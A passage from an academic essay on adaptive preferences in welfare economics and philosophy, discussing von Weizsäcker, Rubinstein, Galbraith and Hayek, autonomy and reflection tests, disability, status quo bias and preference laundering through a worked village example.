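He also proves a converse. Suppose no improving sequence runs in a circle, and people with a given budget eventually settle on the same purchases whatever tastes they started with. Then von Weizsäcker adaptiveness must hold. There is also a function V, independent of anyone's past, such that V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when an improving sequence leads from x to y. Economists could use V much as they once used fixed preferences. Von Weizsäcker (2014) concludes in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* that welfare economics is possible wherever institutions are reasonably stable.

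The technical conditions matter, because von Weizsäcker adaptiveness does not prevent circles by itself. von Weizsäcker gives an example with three baskets, which we can think of as three towns:

| Where people have settled | How they rank the towns |
|---|---|
| A | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B |

People in A want to move to B. Once there, they want to move to C, and from C they want to move back to A. They keep going round in this circle, even though they are glad of every move after making it.

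His theorem excludes this case because it covers only baskets of goods whose quantities can change by tiny amounts. A choice between legal orders, such as the village's, is more like the choice between three towns. Even if villagers never regretted a reform they had wanted, the theorem would not guarantee that a series of reforms makes progress.

### Reaching R in small steps

An improving sequence can reach a state that people would refuse to move to directly. Suppose the village has a third option, order M, which lets women do paid work at home. For each order, the planner asks people who have grown used to it to rate all three.

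| Order people are used to | Score of S | Score of M | Score of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 100 | 110 | 80 |
| M | 90 | 120 | 130 |
| R | 40 | 100 | 200 |

As before, people who are used to S rate R 20 points below S, so they would reject a direct move. But they rate M 10 points above S, and after living under M for long enough, they rate R 10 points above M. The village can therefore reach R in two steps, each of which its inhabitants want at the time. People living under R rate both S and M below it, so they would reject a move back to either.

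These totals come from ordinary individual answers. Among people used to S, women rate M half a point higher than S on average and men rate it half a point lower, so M's total lead over S is 30 − 20 = +10. Once they are used to M, the men no longer mind it, but they still rate R 2 points lower than M. The women now rate R 1.5 points higher than M, so R's total lead over M is 90 − 80 = +10.

Von Weizsäcker gives a short proof that improving sequences cannot run in circles if preferences can be expressed as scores and every state gets its highest score from people who are used to it, as all three states do here. The score can then only rise along the path, so the path can never return to its starting point. People used to S give S a score of 100 and M a score of 110. Once they are used to M, they give M 120 and R 130, and once they are used to R, they give R 200. This short proof requires comparing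 the satisfaction of people with different preferences, which his general proof does not.

The path also depends on people not looking too far ahead. Villagers accustomed to S give M 110 points, but give R only 80. If they realised that M would lead to R, and judged R by their present preferences, they would reject M as well. Von Weizsäcker assumes that people generally prefer a series of improvements to staying put, even though they know their preferences will change along the way. But he also expects political majorities to block reforms they like because they dislike what may follow, which he considers contrary to the spirit of a free society.

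### Cost-benefit analysis and its remaining bias

In a cost-benefit analysis, economists estimate how much people would pay for a project and compare the total with its cost. What people would pay depends on their preferences before the project exists, so the analysis might be pointless if the project then changes those preferences. Von Weizsäcker argues that the analysis is still meaningful if preferences have the property he defined.

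His example is a bridge that costs 100 and that people value at 110 in advance. After it opens, they get used to crossing the river, perhaps by taking jobs on the other side, and come to value it at 150. Their new preferences confirm the decision to build it. If familiarity had instead made people value the bridge less, they might often regret projects they had approved, and a cautious society would stop approving any.

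The guarantee does not extend to rejected projects. Suppose another bridge also costs 100, and people value it at 90 before it exists but would value it at 130 afterwards. The planner will reject it, and nobody will find out that it would have been worth building. Von Weizsäcker calls this a conservative bias and accepts that his theory does not remove it. Even when a bridge is built, the bias leads planners to choose a smaller one than people would want once they were used to it.

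R is a project of this kind, since people reject it in advance but would approve of it afterwards. The same is true of S for people who live under R, so later approval cannot by itself show that the village was wrong to turn a project down.

Von Weizsäcker also thinks that if each person's preferences are adaptive in his sense, the social ranking is likely to be adaptive too, because people will value goods more as those goods become more common. He presents this as a plausibility argument rather than a proof, and the grass-is-greener version of the village is an exception. No one there ever changes which state they prefer, so each person's preferences satisfy his definition, which doesn't depend on how strong a preference is. But the total still reverses, because the women's preference for R weakens from +2 to +1.

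He hopes that markets can overcome some of the bias. A majority might vote against a new product, but an entrepreneur can launch it without a vote, and the majority may come to like it. He mentions Steve Jobs as someone who anticipated changes in customers' preferences. Markets would help in the village only if the bar were a custom rather than a law, because then an employer could hire a few women and let their neighbours get used to it.

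Some systems may differ too much for a series of small steps to lead from one to another. Britain, Germany and Switzerland pay for health care in different ways, and von Weizsäcker observes that the public in each country strongly prefers its own system. He guesses that one of the three is better than the others by the measure V, but he doubts that the other two countries would ever vote to switch to it.

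### Is the end of the path really better?

Christoph Vanberg's *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty* questions how useful V is to a planner. Vanberg considers someone who would accept a move from x to y and then from y to z, but refuses to go straight from x to z. If V is the correct measure of what is good for her, she is wrong to refuse, and a planner could justify forcing her to accept z, much as parents force a child to practise the piano. But von Weizsäcker wanted a theory that respects people's free choices. Vanberg argues that if what matters is that people choose for themselves, a planner does not need to know which state is truly better, and it makes no difference whether preferences are adaptive.

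The village women might reply that they have no free choice for a planner to respect, since the law stops them from taking a job. A planner who left everyone as they were would still be enforcing that law.

Vanberg's other example is addiction. Someone may want each cigarette more than the last and never wish to go back to not smoking. Her preferences seem adaptive in von Weizsäcker's sense, but it is much less plausible that she would agree to the whole sequence in advance. Steps that are each welcome when taken can evidently lead to a bad outcome. Von Weizsäcker also discusses smoking, but treats the smoker as stuck in an inferior position and able to reach a better one if somebody helped her through the difficult early stages of quitting.

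Scholars also disagree about whether people's preferences have the property at all. Von Weizsäcker points to research on habits and regards the long success of Western societies as a kind of proof that they do, because free societies could not plan ahead if people kept turning against what they had chosen. Vanberg replies that other theories could explain why behaviour is fairly predictable, and that much behaviour is not predictable. Von Weizsäcker argues in his 2024 book, *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences*, that the many experimental findings against fixed preferences are consistent with his hypothesis. But fixed preferences are a special case of that hypothesis, so consistency with it does not show how much preferences change.

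### Rubinstein's model

In standard economic theory, prices make people's choices compatible. If ten people want six houses, the price rises until four of them give up. The economist Ariel Rubinstein has studied a model in which everyone's preferences adjust instead, shifting away from whatever is scarce until people's choices are compatible.

Suppose ten villagers can work either in a workshop or in the fields. They all prefer the workshop, one by 10 points, the next by 9, and so on down to 1. The workshop has only six places. If it charged a fee worth 4.5 points, the six keenest villagers would pay it and the other four would go to the fields. If there were no fee but everyone's liking for the workshop fell by 4.5 points, the same six would choose the workshop, and the other four would now prefer the fields.

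Both methods put the same people in the same jobs but give the planner different evidence. With a fee, she can see that a seventh place would be worth having, because the next villager in line would pay up to 4 points for it. After preferences have shifted, nobody would pay anything for a seventh place. All ten villagers have what they want, although by their original preferences the four in the fields have lost 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 points.

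If the workshop really has room for only six people, this shift does little harm and may spare four people some frustration. But if a guild limits the places to six, the shift removes the evidence that the limit harms anyone. A planner who looks for unmet wants will find none and leave the guild alone. Sour grapes have the same effect, but Rubinstein's model does not require anyone to deceive themselves.

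### Paying for something and giving it up

Existing rights can also affect how much people value things, even without upbringing or a long period of adjustment. A planner can ask how much someone would pay to get something, or how much she would accept to give it up. In theory the two amounts are close for inexpensive goods, but in experiments they often aren't.

In 1990 the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman published a series of experiments with coffee mugs. In one of them, students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students without one would pay a median of $2.87. A third group could choose between a mug and a sum of money, and valued the mug at $3.12. Like the owners, these students could go home with either a mug or cash, so the owners' higher price seems to come from already having the mug.

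Vanberg considers biases of this kind consistent with von Weizsäcker's hypothesis. But the size of the gap depends on how researchers measure it. In 2005 Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found no significant gap for mugs when they gave people training, practice rounds and anonymity. Some of the gap may therefore come from misunderstanding the task or from the habit of asking a high price in any sale.

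If people really do want more to give up a right than they would pay to get it, that gap can protect almost any allocation of rights. Suppose a factory gains 120 a year by polluting a river. The residents would pay 80 a year for clean water, but if they already had a right to it, they would want 200 to give it up, again a ratio of 2.5. Whichever side starts with the right would keep it, because the other side would not offer enough to buy it.

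| Who holds the right | What the other side would pay | What the holder would accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 80 | 120 | The factory pollutes |
| Residents | 120 | 200 | The river stays clean |

This is the home-favouring pattern again, because a planner who compares these sums will leave the right with whoever already has it. The effect Sunstein described then becomes a reason to keep any legal starting point. The bias disappears if the factory's gain is below 80 or above 200, because both comparisons then give the same answer.

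### The weight of money

Measuring preferences by what people would pay has another conservative effect. People with more money can offer more for the same satisfaction, so market demand reflects differences in purchasing power. This would be true even if everyone was born with their preferences, and *Herb Gintis on economics and welfare, political economy, and evolution* treats it as a separate criticism from the one Gintis made.

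The villagers express their preferences in points on a common scale, which avoids a problem that would arise if the planner asked how much they would pay. S leaves women with little money of their own, so a woman would pay only 2 coins for each point, while a man would pay 10. Even if S had no effect on the women's preferences and they all answered +4, each woman would offer only 8 coins, while a man who gave the same answer would offer 40.

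| | 60 women at +4 | 40 men at −2 | R's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| In points | +240 | −80 | +160 |
| In coins | +480 | −800 | −320 |

S now wins by a wide margin, although the women want R as strongly as any women in the example. The existing distribution of money protects the social order that produced it, and better schools or secret surveys would not change this result. The planner would have to give more weight to poorer people's coins or stop using coins to measure preferences.

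When the stakes are high, wealth can also explain part of the gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up. A person is richer with a house than without it, and may demand far more to sell it than she could pay to buy it. Wealth hardly matters for a mug worth a few dollars.

### Which assumptions entrench an order

Preference formation entrenches S only if four conditions hold. First, the planner ranks the orders by people's present preferences. Second, those preferences rank S above R. Third, people would have ranked R above S if they had formed their preferences independently of S. Fourth, either no series of smaller reforms leads from S to R with people's approval at each step, or people block such a series because they foresee where it ends.

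None of the models guarantees all four, and some of the assumptions economists use are much weaker than they sound.

| Assumption | Is it enough to entrench an order? |
|---|---|
| Institutions shape preferences | No. The effect can be too small to matter, or can turn people against the order |
| People choose their own tastes with full foresight | No. In an economy with no other flaws, the outcome remains Pareto optimal |
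| People foresee an overcharge or a ban | Only if their demand for the good falls so far that removing the barrier no longer seems worthwhile |
| Von Weizsäcker adaptiveness | No. Fixed preferences satisfy it too |
| Preferences shift until all choices are compatible | Yes, if a rule causes the scarcity and the planner looks only for unmet wants |
| People demand more to give up a right than they would pay for it | Yes, if what the other side stands to gain lies between the two amounts |
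| The planner measures preferences in money | It can be, if the order's supporters are rich enough, and preferences need not change at all |

R's lead of 160 points among people raised under R is not one of the four conditions. S would be just as entrenched if women raised under R came to dislike R, as long as women influenced by neither order would have wanted R strongly enough.

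## Whether the origin of a preference lowers its weight

A planner can accept that order S led the village women to object only mildly to being barred from paid work, and still give their answers full weight. To give them less, she needs a reason to think that the way a person acquired a preference can lower its weight. A critic of consumer society made one of the best-known attempts to give such a reason.

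### Wants that production creates

In *The Dependence Effect*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) argued that rich countries overrate the production of consumer goods. Economists defended more production because it satisfied people's wants, but firms created many of those wants by advertising, and others came from envy of what neighbours bought. In a later edition, Galbraith put total advertising spending in 1987 at about $110 billion. A hungry man wants food without seeing an advertisement for it, so Galbraith inferred that wants that need so much promotion can't be very urgent.

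Galbraith imagined a man whom demons afflict each morning with a passion for silk shirts or orange squash. It would be sensible to help him find these goods. But if he had bred the demons himself, and every purchase stirred them up further, he might do better to reduce the number of demons than to keep buying.

Friedrich Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961) that a want can be important even if it is learned. He agreed that people learn nearly all their wants, and thought the innate ones were probably limited to food, shelter and sex. But if learned wants were unimportant, he argued, literature and the rest of human culture would be unimportant too, since nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote them. Schools also work hard to give children a taste for poetry, and nobody thinks the taste is worthless because a teacher produced it.

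This refutes the view that a want matters less simply because society taught it, but Galbraith's claim was narrower. He accepted that wants with frivolous or even immoral origins could still deserve satisfaction. He objected to justifying production by the wants that production itself had created.

Whether that objection works depends on how one counts satisfied and unsatisfied wants. Suppose a man has five wants and satisfies four of them. A firm gives him three new wants and sells him what he needs to satisfy them. He now has seven satisfied wants instead of four, and still has one unsatisfied. The firm has helped him if satisfied wants are good in themselves, but he is no better off if the point is to avoid frustration.

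Hayek also conceded that Galbraith would have a point if producers could deliberately determine what people want. He thought they couldn't, because firms compete with one another and consumers learn from one another's example. This defence is weaker in the village, where a girl hears the same message from her parents, her teachers and the law, and knows no woman with a job whose example might change her mind. Hayek's argument is therefore stronger for a taste for Jane Austen than for a preference formed without any rival influence.

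### The critic has an upbringing too

Hayek pointed out that people's surroundings shape their opinions as well as their tastes. A critic who condemns S must have learned her egalitarian views somewhere, perhaps from teachers in a society like R. If S's influence lowers the weight of the village women's answers, then R's influence also lowers the weight of the critic's views. It also casts doubt on any standard she uses to decide which influence is worse. Appealing to someone with a better education wouldn't solve the problem, because teachers shaped that person's views too.

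She might accept this and discount everyone equally, but that wouldn't change the ranking. Halving every answer changes the village's total from −20 to −10, and S still wins. To change the ranking, she has to discount some people more than others.

The women are the obvious candidates, since S lowered their expectations. But the women are the ones who support R.

| Weight of each woman's +1 | Weight of each man's −2 | R's lead |
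|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 60 − 80 = −20 |
| Half | Half | 30 − 40 = −10 |
| Half | Full | 30 − 80 = −50 |
| Full | Half | 60 − 40 = +20 |

Discounting the women's answers because S shaped them makes S more secure. R wins only if the planner cuts the weight of the men's answers by more than a quarter, and the men's upbringing gives her no reason to do so, because they answer −2 whichever order they grew up in. To help these women, she has to conclude that they have more at stake than their answers suggest, which requires different evidence from the claim that their answers should count for less.

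Because of the regress, we can't discount a preference merely for having a social origin. We can still discount it for a particular fault in how it formed, just as we can consider astronomy more reliable than astrology even though all beliefs have social origins. But the critic has to name the fault. Nebel (2015) shows why with an example in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*. If legislators once decided by coin toss that people should drive on the left, it would be a fallacy to infer from this alone that the country has no reason to drive on the left today.

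Philosophers have suggested that a preference may be faulty because it is not autonomous, because it conflicts with the person's flourishing, or because it would not survive reflection.

### Lack of autonomy

Elster thought that sour grapes undermine autonomy because they change a person's desires without her awareness. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees but thinks Elster did not adequately explain why this undermines autonomy. He argues that such preferences depend on covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains them, and so has not decided on them for herself.

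The fox fits Colburn's account well. He can keep believing the grapes are sour only if he doesn't notice that he believes it because they are out of reach. The injured violinist who sets out to care more about teaching knows what she is doing, so on Colburn's account her new preference can be autonomous.

A hidden cause does not always discredit a preference, though. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, considers someone who discovers the real cause of her preference for ice-cream and keeps the preference. The cause may be a poor reason to eat ice-cream, but she doesn't need it as a reason, because she likes the taste. Bruckner distinguishes what causes a preference from what justifies it, and what first produced it from what sustains it. He concludes that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed covertly.

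The test also misses some of the people it was meant to identify. Sen wrote about beggars and dominated housewives who suppress their suffering to survive. Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, observes that such people often know they are suffering and work hard not to dwell on it, so they are not fooling themselves. The philosopher David Zimmerman worried for a similar reason that Elster could not distinguish character planning from self-abnegation, in which a person with very few options consciously gets rid of the desires that make her unhappy. A village woman who trains herself to stop wanting a job has made her own decision, even though S left her few alternatives.

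Begon gives the example of female genital cutting. Suppose one girl wants it and another does not, and neither has thought about it. A test of how people form preferences should treat the two girls alike, yet we may well distrust only the first girl's preference. We might even distrust the preference of a third girl who has thought carefully and wants the procedure because she needs to marry and no man will marry her without it. Her reasoning is sound, and the problem is the marriage customs that give her this reason.

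### Conflict with basic flourishing

Serene Khader rejects tests of autonomy partly because they would cast suspicion on preferences that nobody has a public reason to question. Her own definition instead covers preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing and that the person would probably not have formed in better conditions.

The malnourished women whom Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh illustrate this approach well. To see that something was wrong, a planner needs to know only that they lacked food and clean water and would hardly have settled for this in better circumstances. She does not need to know whether they had deceived themselves, resigned themselves or never learned about nutrition. The definition also does not imply that they reasoned badly.

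A nun who fasts severely is a harder case. Suppose she grew up hungry, found comfort in a religious order, and would have become a teacher if her parents had been richer. Her fasting damages her health, she took it up in bad conditions, and she would not have taken it up in better ones. Khader's definition therefore seems to cover her wish to fast, but many people would hesitate to discount it. A defender of the definition could answer that religious discipline is part of flourishing for some people. The case would then depend on the account of flourishing, and the nun's history would matter very little.

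This brings back the regress. Village elders who believe that women flourish at home could apply the same definition to a girl who wants a job. If her home was unhappy, and a happier one would have made her content to stay there, they could call her ambition adaptive. The planner thinks the elders are wrong about flourishing, but she learned her view somewhere too. The test is safest for matters like starvation, on which people agree even when they disagree about nearly everything else, and least safe for paid work, which the village disagrees about.

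### Failure to survive reflection

A third approach lets the person herself judge whether her preference should count. In *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009), Bruckner argues that many preferences that other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He asks whether the person would keep a preference after reflecting on it, and he later added that she should reflect both on what she prefers and on how she came to prefer it.

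This gives sensible results in ordinary life. A man who fails to become a professional footballer may turn to coaching and come to love it. He knows that he would never have tried it if his first plan had worked, and he still enjoys it. The fox, however, would be troubled to recognize why he came to think the grapes were sour.

But people reflect with values that they also learned. *The Desire Machine* describes an extreme imaginary case, in which a minor operation makes a person desire everything that actually happens. All her desires are then satisfied, and she has no motive to change anything. Since she approves of everything, she presumably also approves of the operation and of the person it made her. She could reflect on her preferences and their history for years without finding anything to regret.

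The paper uses the machine to argue against the view that a person's good consists in satisfied desires. Someone who holds that view must judge a change of desires by either the old desires or the new ones. Judging by the old desires makes nearly every change a mistake, including growing up, because a person who stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about. Judging by the new desires makes it best to want whatever is easy to get, so the machine is the best choice of all. Requiring a person's desires to be coherent does not help much, since Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted his other desires well.

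The paper's solution is to weight each satisfied desire by how fitting it is, meaning how far its object is worth desiring:

well-being = f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + … + fₙsₙ

Here sᵢ is 1 if desire i is satisfied and 0 if not, and fᵢ is its fittingness. Suppose a woman outside the machine has six satisfied desires with an average fittingness of 0.8, while inside it she would have ten with an average of 0.3. Her well-being falls from 4.8 to 3 if she goes in. The weights depend on what she desires, not on where the desires came from, so a desire for clean water would count in full even if a government campaign had implanted it. The paper accepts the drawback that well-being no longer depends only on what people want.

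The tests for autonomy, flourishing and reflection can disagree about the same village. Suppose that basic flourishing includes having an income of one's own.

| Woman under S | Free of hidden influence? | Consistent with flourishing? | Survives reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks jobs are dull only because she can't have one, and would change her mind if she realised this | No | No | No |
| Trained herself to stop wanting a job, and stands by her decision | Yes | No | Yes |
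| Loves gardening, which she took up because of the bar without realising it, and still loves it once she knows | No | Yes | Yes |

A planner who discounts every preference that fails at least one test will dismiss the gardener's pleasure in her garden. If the planner discounts only preferences that fail every test, the woman who trained herself to give up will look like a satisfied supporter of S.

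### Disability and the charge of adaptation

Disabled people rate their own lives about as highly as other people do, and sometimes more highly. Many refuse cures. Begon notes that this surprises non-disabled people so much that it is called the "disability paradox". Crawley (2022), in *What Is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?*, describes a philosophical dispute that is roughly between the bad-difference view, that disability makes a person worse off, and the mere-difference view, that it does not. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes defends the mere-difference view.

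Disabled people's accounts of their lives seem to be good evidence for Barnes's side, but an opponent can reply that they have merely adapted. Barnes warns that misapplying the idea of adaptive preferences can "simply entrench pre-existing biases". Suppose a deaf woman says that her life is good. A listener who is certain that deafness is a misfortune concludes that she has lowered her standards and ignores what she said. He does not dismiss a hearing man's contentment, although that man has grown used to his body too. The listener suspects adaptation only because he already believes that deafness is bad, and no deaf person can correct him as long as he reasons this way.

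The idea of adaptive preferences was supposed to help people whose society had taught them to accept too little. In this exchange it protects the majority's opinion from the people who know most about the subject. Village men could use it the same way against women who have moved from R and like having jobs, by saying that these women have simply got used to working. In her *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes objects that her two critics fail to appreciate the special problems of evidence in philosophical discussions of disability.

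Some disabled people are also better placed to compare life with and without a disability than those who doubt them. A woman who went blind at thirty has lived with and without sight, while most sighted people have lived only one way. A person blind since birth has also lived only one way, so she is as well placed to compare as her sighted critics.

However, if planners accepted every report of contentment, Begon points out, mistreatment might never come to light, because nobody would complain. She proposes to separate two questions that the term "adaptive preference" combines. One is whether a preference is a poor guide to how well a person's life is going, and the other is whether it is a poor guide to what justice requires others to give her. A preference can be a poor guide to one without being a poor guide to the other. Suppose a wheelchair user says that she has a good life and does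 not expect the town hall to install a ramp. The planner can believe that her life is good, but her low expectations do not settle whether the town owes her a ramp.

Begon adds that the reliability of people's preferences depends on how one asks about them. People's choices and expressions of satisfaction may mislead a planner even when their answers about what they would want if they had other options do not. Baber's reply to Nussbaum relies on the same point.

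### Dorsey's red herring

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, thinks the focus on adaptation is a mistake. He takes no position on whether the usual examples are problematic. His claim is that if they are, it cannot be because they are adaptive. One way to argue for this is to change one feature of an example at a time:

1. A woman in a poor household has learned to prefer eating less than her sons, and she is malnourished. Something is wrong.
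2. Another woman has the same preference and is just as malnourished, but she could always have eaten as much as she liked. She did not adapt to scarcity, yet her condition is equally worrying.
3. A short boy who will never be a basketball star comes to prefer chess. He has adapted, but nobody thinks that his love of chess should count for less.
4. The harm therefore explains what is wrong in the first case, and the adaptation does not.

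The last step does not follow. Smoking explains many cases of lung cancer, even though some smokers never get it and some people who get it never smoked. Adaptation could likewise explain part of what is wrong in some examples even though it is harmless in others. The argument needs the stronger claim that once we account for the woman's malnutrition, her lack of options and any false beliefs she has about food, learning that she also adapted should not change how much weight we give her preference.

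That is plausible for malnutrition, where the other facts are bad enough. It is less obvious when nobody is worse off by any outside standard. Dorsey discussed such a case in 2010, which Nebel retells. Erin spent years trying to become a great dancer and failed. To avoid further frustration, she changed her preferences and became a successful painter. She now prefers a great painter's life to a great dancer's. Dorsey argued at the time that painting was still not the better life for her, because which life is better for a person can't depend on which is more likely to happen.

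Nebel thinks this principle is too strong. Switching to the metric system might be bad for the United States only because the country already uses something else, so what is likely to happen can affect what is best. He also asks whether he would be better off as a great basketball player than as a decent philosopher. To be a great basketball player, he would need athletic ambition he lacks, and he would have to love philosophy less. He is inclined to think that his existing attitudes can properly influence which life is better for him. On his view, the fact that Erin adapted does not settle whether her preference is a good guide to her well-being.

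### The case for giving extra weight to what exists

Nebel argues that status quo bias can be fully rational. He defines it as a tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo.

One argument is directed at the view that preferences can be irrational only if they are uninformed or arbitrary. More information often does not remove status quo bias, and the bias appears in experiments where nobody seems to lack any relevant facts. To call the bias arbitrary, a critic has to say that the status quo gives us no reason to prefer it. That is a claim about what is worth preferring, and people who judge preferences only by other preferences cannot make it. Economists who treat preferences as given therefore struggle to justify dismissing status quo bias as a mistake.

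Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for irrational preference for the status quo. They ask whether someone who opposes increasing some quantity would also oppose decreasing it. If so, she has to explain why the present level is best. Critics of technologies that would make people more intelligent usually don't want people to become less intelligent either, so Bostrom and Ord ask them for an explanation. The cost of switching can be a good one, and so can uncertainty about the alternative.

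Nebel adds another explanation from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who held that we have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with things of equal or greater value. In the Book of Job, God allows Satan to destroy Job's family and later gives Job ten more children, but Job still has reason to wish he had kept his original family. On Cohen's view, we should value some buildings, traditions and institutions in a similar way, as the particular things they are.

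Suppose a town has an old theatre worth 10, and could replace it with a new one worth 11. If destroying something valuable counts as an extra loss of 2, the town should keep the old theatre. If the new theatre had been there first, the town should have kept that one. A preference for whichever theatre already exists is therefore not by itself evidence of confusion or any other mistake.

The principle gives much less support for preserving an unjust institution. Cohen's reason applies only to things that have value, and Nebel says that injustice has disvalue, so there is no reason of this kind to preserve it. Many societies contain both valuable things and injustice. Cohen's example was ancient Egypt, which had both the pyramids and slavery. Nebel believes that injustice usually matters more than preservation, but that people who do the right thing may still have reason to regret what they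 lose.

Perhaps the village women meet every evening to spin and sing, a custom that would die out if many of them took jobs. The planner then has some reason to protect the evenings but none, on Nebel's reading, to protect the bar on women taking jobs. If the evenings can continue only under the bar, the women would have to give up their freedom to preserve them. A villager who believes that the bar is just will reply that it, like the singing, is valuable and should be kept. Cohen's principle cannot settle this, because it applies only after people have decided what is valuable. Nebel warns that people may give the principle too much weight and use it to rationalise a liking for whatever they have, and a villager who has never seen R might easily do so.

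### When origin is evidence

The origin of a preference matters most to a planner who treats preferences as evidence of what is good for people. Suppose the planner thinks there is an even chance that life under the existing social order suits a particular woman, and asks her whether she is content. The planner's conclusion should depend on how often women would say yes if that life suited them and how often they would say yes if it did not.

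| Pressure to adapt | Says she is content if S suits her | Says she is content if S does not suit her | Chance that S suits her, if she says she is content | Chance that S does not suit her, if she says she is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% | 20% | 82% | 89% |
| Strong | 90% | 80% | 53% | 67% |

When a woman is under strong pressure, her answer that she is "content" gives the planner little evidence about how well off she is. It isn't evidence that she is badly off either. To conclude that, the planner needs other facts, such as how much the woman eats or what happened to women who left. A complaint is still informative, because few women under such pressure complain even when they have good reason to. Evidence of adaptation is therefore a stronger reason to discount reports of contentment than to discount complaints.

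So the origin of a preference is a reason to doubt it when the person would have formed it whether or not the thing was good for her. The fox would have called the grapes sour however sweet they were. Coping often works this way, and a distinction Nebel borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit helps to explain why. Some reasons for a preference come from the thing preferred, and others come from the benefits of preferring it. Contentment may help a poor woman get through the day, which is a good reason for her to want to be content. But that reason comes from the benefits of contentment, so it is not evidence of how good her life is. The doubt grows if someone else gains from the preference and controls what she hears, as Mill thought husbands did. Hayek would have had to admit the same if one firm had controlled every shop and newspaper.

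Preferences thoroughly shaped by society can still be good evidence of what suits people who have tried the alternatives, heard from those who disagree and remained free to change their minds. A taste for novels usually forms this way. A child may start reading because of a teacher, but she can find out whether she enjoys it, compare it with football, and stop. By the same standard, a woman who has lived with and without sight deserves more trust about blindness than an onlooker who has only imagined it.

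On the preference satisfaction view, a preference's origin cannot lower its weight, and a planner can ask only whether people really have the preferences they state.

The women in the village all say that R is better, even though everything about S pushed them towards accepting the bar. Their agreement is strong evidence that R would suit them better, because they agree despite an upbringing designed to prevent it. Their answer of +1 is much weaker evidence of how much better R would be for them, because S would have kept the number low whether they had a little or a great deal to gain.

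## Ways to correct for how preferences were formed

A planner who distrusts the village women's +1 has to correct it or do without it. Economists and philosophers have proposed ways to do both. All of these methods require facts that aren't in the villagers' totals and let someone set aside what the villagers say.

### Excluding antisocial preferences

Preference laundering means excluding or correcting some preferences before they enter a welfare judgement. In *Anti-preferences*, Kreitner gives the usual reasons for it: people may be badly informed, or their preferences may be evil, antisocial or not about their own interests.

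The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi argued in 1977 for excluding antisocial preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He would still count a sadist's other preferences. In his view, utilitarians count other people's satisfaction out of goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards a sadist does not require anyone to help him hurt people.

To apply this in the village, the planner would have to find out why each man answers −2. If more than a quarter of each man's answer comes from a wish to keep women down, order R wins once she removes that part. But a man who only wants his dinner cooked has no malice toward anyone, so she would leave his −2 unchanged.

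The filter can also work against the women. Suppose 0.3 of each woman's +1 is resentment that the men have all the money. Removing it lowers the women's total from 60 to 42, so R loses by 38 instead of 20. People often resent an injustice, so a filter that removes resentment can help preserve the injustice.

The political theorist Robert Goodin gave a more general defence in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). He argued that we count people's preferences because we respect the people who have them, and that the same respect gives us reason to leave some preferences out. Goodin was interested in filtering the preferences that go into a social decision, rather than forbidding certain results, as a constitution can. People already do some of this filtering themselves, because they are ashamed to give certain reasons in public and have desires they would rather not have.

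Excluding only the preferences that people would disown gives the planner little power over those people. In the village it would also change very little, because people under Order S are taught that a woman's place is at home, so a man can say so in public without embarrassment.

### Informed preferences

Other forms of preference laundering correct people's mistakes. Voorhoeve discusses a demanding version, by the philosopher Richard Arneson, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*. On Arneson's view, a person's welfare depends on the preferences she would have for herself after deliberating calmly for an ideal length of time, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. The government doesn't need its own theory of the good life, because each person's considered preferences supply one.

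In later work on behavioural welfare economics, Sunstein proposes that regulators should generally respect people's choices about their own lives, but only if those choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free from behavioural biases. He would still let regulators override some informed choices, because people can choose ends that make their lives worse.

Better information could change the result in the village. Suppose the women wrongly believe that workshops are dangerous, and learning the truth raises their average answer from 1 to 1.4. R then wins by 4 points. The planner has only corrected a false belief, which the women would presumably want.

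Information may not undo the effects of an upbringing, though. A well-informed woman may still feel uneasy about leaving the house because her mother scolded her for it when she was six. In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a stricter test, in which a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. This process, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, might cure the woman's unease. However, the earlier and more firmly parents instil a desire, the more likely it is to pass Brandt's test.

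The planner also has to decide what "fully informed" means, such as whether a woman needs to know how a job would feel after ten years, or how S trained her to think about jobs. Fumagalli reports the objection that economists cannot settle such questions without assumptions about what is good for people, and that different methods identify different informed preferences. Nussbaum thinks any acceptable procedure will contain so many values that it is in effect an account of the good.

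Relying on informed preferences also gives a lot of power to whoever works them out. A woman who says +1 can't easily refute an expert who claims she would say +2 if she knew more. She would find it just as hard to refute an expert, hired by the village elders, who claimed she would say −1.

In 2010, Dorsey instead looked for a way to characterise people's preferences that would remove their bias towards what they are likely to get. He relied on a principle he called Independence, that likelihood has no bearing on which life is better. He applied the same principle to Erin, the dancer who became a painter.

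One could apply Independence by asking what a woman would prefer if she did not know which social order she lived under. Nebel objects that people cannot keep a preference for the status quo if they do not know what the status quo is, so this procedure assumes that the preference is irrational without showing why. John Rawls similarly asked people to choose principles of justice without knowing their own talents, but he recognised that he was making a moral claim when he treated talents as irrelevant.

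Ignorance of this kind would not help the village much either, because a woman who forgot which order she lived under would still have the tastes she acquired there. She would no longer favour S because it was the existing order, but she might still care very little about having a job.

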